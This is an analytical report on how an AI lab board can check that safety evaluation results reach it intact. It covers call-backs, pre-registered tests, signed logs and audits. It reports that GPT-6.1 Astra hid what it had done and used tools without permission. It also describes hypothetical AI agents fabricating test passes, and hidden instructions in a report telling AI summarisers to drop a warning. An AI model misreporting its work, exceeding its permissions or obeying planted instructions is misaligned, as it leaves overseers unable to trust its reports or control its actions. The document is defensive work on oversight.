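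A lab can measure c by giving both assistants the same forgeries and finding what share of those that fooled the first also fooled the second. This is more useful than comparing overall scores, since two assistants can both score 90% and fail on the same documents. A model from another company will probably have a lower c than a copy of the first assistant, but the lab should still test it, because companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways.

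A copy of the same model can still catch an occasional slip, because models don't always give the same answer twice. It can also help if it has different information. If Seymour had been able to look up the directors in a register that Claudius couldn't edit, it might have rejected the minutes even though both were the same model. Anthropic's clothing agent was more successful than Seymour, and the company thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate.

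### How far current defences can be trusted

Models vary too much in their resistance to hidden instructions for a single attack success rate to be useful. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that in larger evaluations some AI reviewers remained highly vulnerable, while others were considerably more resistant. A director's AI assistant could be at either end of that range, so the lab has to test the one it uses, with its real instructions and permissions.

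Even if an assistant resists 99% of attacks, an outsider who sends 100 different ones, each with an independent 1% chance of working, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A finance employee who received 100 strange requests would become suspicious, but an assistant that treats each email separately may not, unless the lab also watches for repeated attempts.

A test with no failures also leaves some doubt. If none of 1,000 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. It could be much higher for kinds of attack that nobody tried, and attackers will look for those. The testers should therefore include people who are free to invent their own tricks, as the journalists were. Long spent more than 140 messages persuading the first version of Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, an approach that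 standard tests would probably not have included.

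## A model release decision: which check meets which threat

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised task and reporting its own work. These results reached people who could stop the release, and they stopped it. Very little is public about how the results reached them.

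### How the results reached the decision

GPT-6.1 Astra tried to hide what it had and hadn't done, and used outside tools without asking permission, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problems to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

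Beaumont calls the decision a delay, and Gangwar calls it a cancellation. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) describes the normal route for such evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's safety and security committee oversees the decision. None of the press accounts says whether the results for GPT-6.1 Astra took this route, what the two evaluations and their scores were, who made the final decision, or what the directors saw. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral".

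The route itself was changing, as OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Financial Times had also reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

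The decision is some evidence that OpenAI's staff can deliver bad news. The company had little reason to invent a failure the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response. But outsiders only see cases where a bad result got through. If someone had left the result out and OpenAI had released the model, the release would have looked like an ordinary launch.

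A model that misreports its work causes a further problem if the lab has already used it. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that, under guidelines OpenAI published the same day, labs should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading. If GPT-6.1 Astra had graded another model's tests, somebody would need to check those grades too.

### What the rules require

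OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should not continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, without structured safety documents. Ideally, these would take the form of a safety case, which argues from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Several senior people, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and each could veto the run.

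As with dual approval of a payment, these vetoes are worth much less if everyone relies on the same document.

For releases, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI also decides in advance which test scores may show that a model has become more dangerous. The company says only that it "may" consult outside experts. The framework protects unreleased model weights with detailed logs and approval by several people. It describes no comparable protection for test results, although OpenAI may have one.

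The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a review of a safety case before the company launches a model that has reached a critical level of a dangerous ability. Anthropic's policy relies on risk reports like the one METR reviewed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine elements that labs' policies share, including when to test and when to halt development. The element that comes closest to protecting results on their way to decision-makers is a general commitment to internal and external oversight.

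The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model the code covers, including their reasons for going ahead with it. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The code doesn't require companies to show these samples to their own boards, so the AI Office could see more primary evidence than the board does.

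California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that honestly repeats an AI agent's false test result might not break the law, particularly if it had made a reasonable effort to check. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a lab to register its tests in advance or sign its logs.

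Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter legislation in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the leading companies shape the rules in their own favour.

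Even if Sacks is right about who would benefit, the evaluators might still catch a missing result. Jackson had argued in September that governments should judge whether models are safe enough to release, because the companies have strong financial reasons to go ahead. That would remove one conflict of interest, but officials also depend on labs for information. Jackson notes that OpenAI seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

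### Five threats to one release

Suppose a lab's board committee has to decide on Friday whether to release a new model. The risk report relies on 200 tests that AI agents ran, and each director has a ten-page summary.

On Thursday night, the engineer who controls the release receives a message from the chief executive's account. It claims that the committee has already approved the release and tells the engineer to launch the model now. A call-back check would expose the forgery, but reading the test logs would not, because the logs are genuine and may even support a release. The lab could also build dual approval into the release system, so that a launch requires two committee members to sign with physical security keys, which someone who has stolen an email account wouldn't have.

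Next, suppose the chief executive tells the committee that the external evaluator has phoned to withdraw a serious objection, but the caller was an impostor. The security keys don't help, because the chief executive would sign in good faith. The committee has to contact the evaluator itself, using details it already holds, and ask what changed.

In the third case, one of the 200 tests found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a manager left out that result. The directors could verify the other 199 results and still not notice the omission. They need a list of tests that the lab registered in advance, so that they can tell a result is missing.

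Each entry on the list should give the questions, the number of runs, the pass mark and the scoring method. If the lab fixes only the name of the test, a manager can run it 20 times and report the best score. The lab should give a copy of the list to someone outside the testing team before the first run. Staff can still try other tests if they label them as additions.

Medicine provides the best evidence for registration, because researchers have to register the outcomes they will measure in many clinical trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials on heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of 25 published after 2000, when registration had become standard. Other things changed over the same period, so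 registration may not explain the whole drop.

Registration also needs somebody to compare the list with the results. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting.

In the fourth case, the agents ran 160 tests but reported 200 passes. Counting the tests in a log that the agents can't alter would reveal the discrepancy. Checking the registered list wouldn't, because every entry has a result. Calling the employee who passed on the report wouldn't help either, because the employee believes it.

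A signed log makes alterations visible. The computer that runs the tests adds a hash of the previous entry to each new one. A hash is a short code computed from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. The computer also signs each entry with a key that neither the agents nor the testing team can use. If anyone later edits or deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match. The lab should also send the latest hash to an outsider every day, because someone who obtained the key could otherwise rewrite the whole log without being detected.

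The signature shows only that nobody has changed the record since the computer wrote it. If a broken tool made the model fail a task, the signed record will still contain a misleadingly low score.

The log should also identify the version of the model that was tested. Labs often continue training after the first tests, so the committee might be reading results from an earlier version. A hash of the weights works as a fingerprint, which the lab can check against the model it is about to release. An outsider can compare the two fingerprints without seeing the weights. The fingerprint should also cover the model's standing instructions and safeguards, because these can change its behaviour as much as further training.

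A fingerprint in a log can be trusted only if the computer that wrote it can be trusted. To test whether the recorded answers came from the fingerprinted model, an evaluator could pick some at random, rerun the same questions through that model on a machine the testing team doesn't control, and compare the answers. The settings would have to match, because a model can otherwise answer the same question differently.

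Directors could also check some test records themselves. If they pick 10 of the 200 at random, and 40 are false, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. But if only two are false, the chance is about 10%, and they would need to read 137 records to raise it to 90%. A random sample of 10 can therefore expose an agent that fabricates often, but it will probably miss a single false result on biological weapons. Directors should read the records of the most important tests in full and sample the rest. They or an independent person must choose the sample, because a manager could pick 10 good records.

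In the last case, the test results are complete and true, but an evaluator's report contains hidden instructions for AI assistants to leave out its main warning. The evaluator did send the report, perhaps unaware that someone had tampered with the template, so calling to confirm the sender would not reveal the problem. Signed test logs don't help either, because the error is in the AI assistant's summary. A director who reads the conclusions in the original report would see the warning.

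A second summary from another company's model might also mention the warning, especially if the director asks that model for the strongest reasons against release.

### Who could do the checking

Part-time directors can't do all this themselves. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett proposes that internal auditors help them. These are employees who examine whether a company's controls work. They are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. At an AI lab, they could find weaknesses in risk management, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and receive concerns from whistleblowers.

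Banks and other large companies have used internal audit for decades, so an AI lab would not have to invent it. The EU code already asks signatories to provide this kind of assurance to the board or another independent body. Schuett argues that AI labs should use internal audit, but nobody has measured whether it improves their decisions.

Audits can also give false reassurance. FACC's outside auditors raised no objection to a payment process in which one employee held all the bank cards. An auditor at a lab should therefore trace a few results from the original test to the board's summary, instead of asking managers whether the procedure exists. The auditor would also need the technical skill to tell a failed test from a broken one, which few people have.

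Direct access to staff helps most in finding results that nobody registered. An engineer might mention an alarming experiment that never became an official test. But staff can't expose a fabricated report if they believe it, and one unhappy employee may give a selective account. The committee should speak to several people who worked on different parts of the evaluation and ask for the records they mention.

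A second analysis by people outside the first team can catch both omissions and overconfidence. Honest analysts often disagree about the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. A board that hears from only one team won't see where other careful analysts might disagree.

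The second team should write down its conclusion before it sees the first team's. It also needs the full records, because two teams that receive the same selected results can make the same mistake. METR's outside reviewers needed access to Anthropic's internal report to find that the company's public "not yet" concealed an estimate close to the threshold.

A second analysis must also arrive in time to inform the decision. Jackson describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released before the one it shelved. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, although it often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. The institute published these results after the release, though OpenAI may have seen some of them earlier.

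### The checks compared

In the table, "measured" means researchers have quantitative results for the check or something close to it. "Cases" means real incidents support it, and "argued" means only reasoning supports it so far.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back check | Forged message | An honest sender whom someone deceived | Cases |
| Dual approval with security keys | Forged message | Anything both approvers believe | Cases for dual approval, argued for keys at labs |
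| Contacting the original source | Deceived executive | Facts the source leaves out | Cases |
| Tests registered in advance | Left-out result | Fabricated results, unregistered tests | Measured in medicine, argued for labs |
| Comparing reports with signed logs | Fabricated AI report | Bad data at the time of recording | Measured for comparison with logs, argued for signing |
| Fingerprint of the model | Results from another version | False results from the right version | Argued |
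| Directors sampling records | Frequent fabrication | A few false results among many | Argued |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Left-out results, fabricated reports | A forgery on the day of release | Argued |
| Direct access to staff | Left-out result | Errors the staff believe | Cases |
| Second analysis by outsiders | Left-out results, overconfident conclusions | Records they never receive | Cases |
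| Reading key pages in the original | Manipulated AI summary | False statements in the original | Argued |

A check with weaker evidence behind it may still be worth using if it takes little effort. Comparing two fingerprints takes seconds, and a lab doesn't need a trial to know that testing the wrong model is a mistake. Internal audit takes much more effort, so a lab should record what its auditors find and whether the findings change any decision.

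If a lab could run only a few of these checks, I would start with call-backs, registered tests and logs that the agents can't edit, and have the directors read the most important pages and records themselves. Together these cover all five threats, provided each call-back goes to the original source of the claim.

### What the checks cost

Outside analysis causes most of the delay. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which may be longer than a lab wants to hold back a finished model, and Jackson points out that competitors may take advantage of any delay. A lab can save time by letting evaluators start during training, so that they only have to check late changes at the end. Registration adds little delay because the lab has to plan its tests anyway.

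The checks also use computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. Monitoring models at work is a much bigger job than signing a test log, but the figure gives an idea of how much extra computing a lab will accept for safety when it is worried enough.

Every extra reader of the raw records could leak them. Transcripts of biological tests may contain dangerous details, and other records may reveal research methods. Directors and auditors can read the records on the lab's own computers without taking copies. A lab could also give them a version without the most dangerous steps, but someone independent should choose what to remove.

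False alarms are likely too. If each of 200 registered tests has a 2% chance of an innocent problem, such as a crash or a duplicate run, a release will have four gaps to explain on average. An auditor could deal with the routine ones and send the committee any gap in a test for a dangerous ability. Vetoes can also cause false alarms. If three people can each veto a training run, and each independently blocks 5% of safe runs by mistake, they will stop about 14% of safe runs. Someone who wants to sabotage the lab also needs to deceive only one of them to stop a run.

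### Emergencies

Sometimes waiting is so dangerous that the lab has to act before anyone can complete the normal checks. For example, an agent may be breaking into another company's computers, or criminals may have found a way around a released model's safeguards. But if the lab drops the checks whenever someone declares an emergency, attackers will declare one to avoid them.

The solution is to make it easy to stop things and hard to start them. OpenAI already does some of this. It can halt a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A training run also stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI's September guidelines also recommend an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, so an attacker who hides an alert from staff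 would cause a pause instead of preventing one. The pause doesn't help if the attacker can silence the monitoring itself.

A lab could let any of several duty officers immediately stop a training run, cut off a model's network access or withdraw it from customers. The order would expire after 24 hours unless the committee completed its normal checks and confirmed it. A forged warning could then disrupt the lab's work for a day, which is tolerable. OpenAI chose to pause its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

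Stopping can also do harm. A hospital may depend on the model, so the lab should be ready to switch customers to an older version. An attacker could also send repeated false warnings until staff start ignoring them. Each stop should still take effect at once, but after the second stop in a week, somebody senior should have to trace the warning to its source within an hour.

The emergency route should never allow anyone to publish weights, remove a safeguard or open a model to the general public. These are the actions an attacker would most want, and the lab may be unable to undo them.

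A limited release could still help in a real emergency. Suppose criminals are attacking hospitals through an unknown software flaw, and the lab's unreleased model could help fix it. Two people from different parts of the lab, neither of whom made the request, would have to approve the release. One would call the national cybersecurity agency, on a number already on file, to confirm that the attack is real. The other would look at the logs of the model's tests for dangerous abilities. The lab could then let a short list of defenders use the model on the lab's own servers for 72 hours.

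These steps might take an hour or two. That delay matters during an attack, but someone who has invented the emergency would have to deceive the agency as well as the lab. The people who approve the release should not be able to waive the call, however senior the person asking.

The lab should run drills that simulate both genuine and forged emergencies, and count how often staff skip a step. If every drill rewards speed, staff will learn to obey any message that sounds urgent enough.
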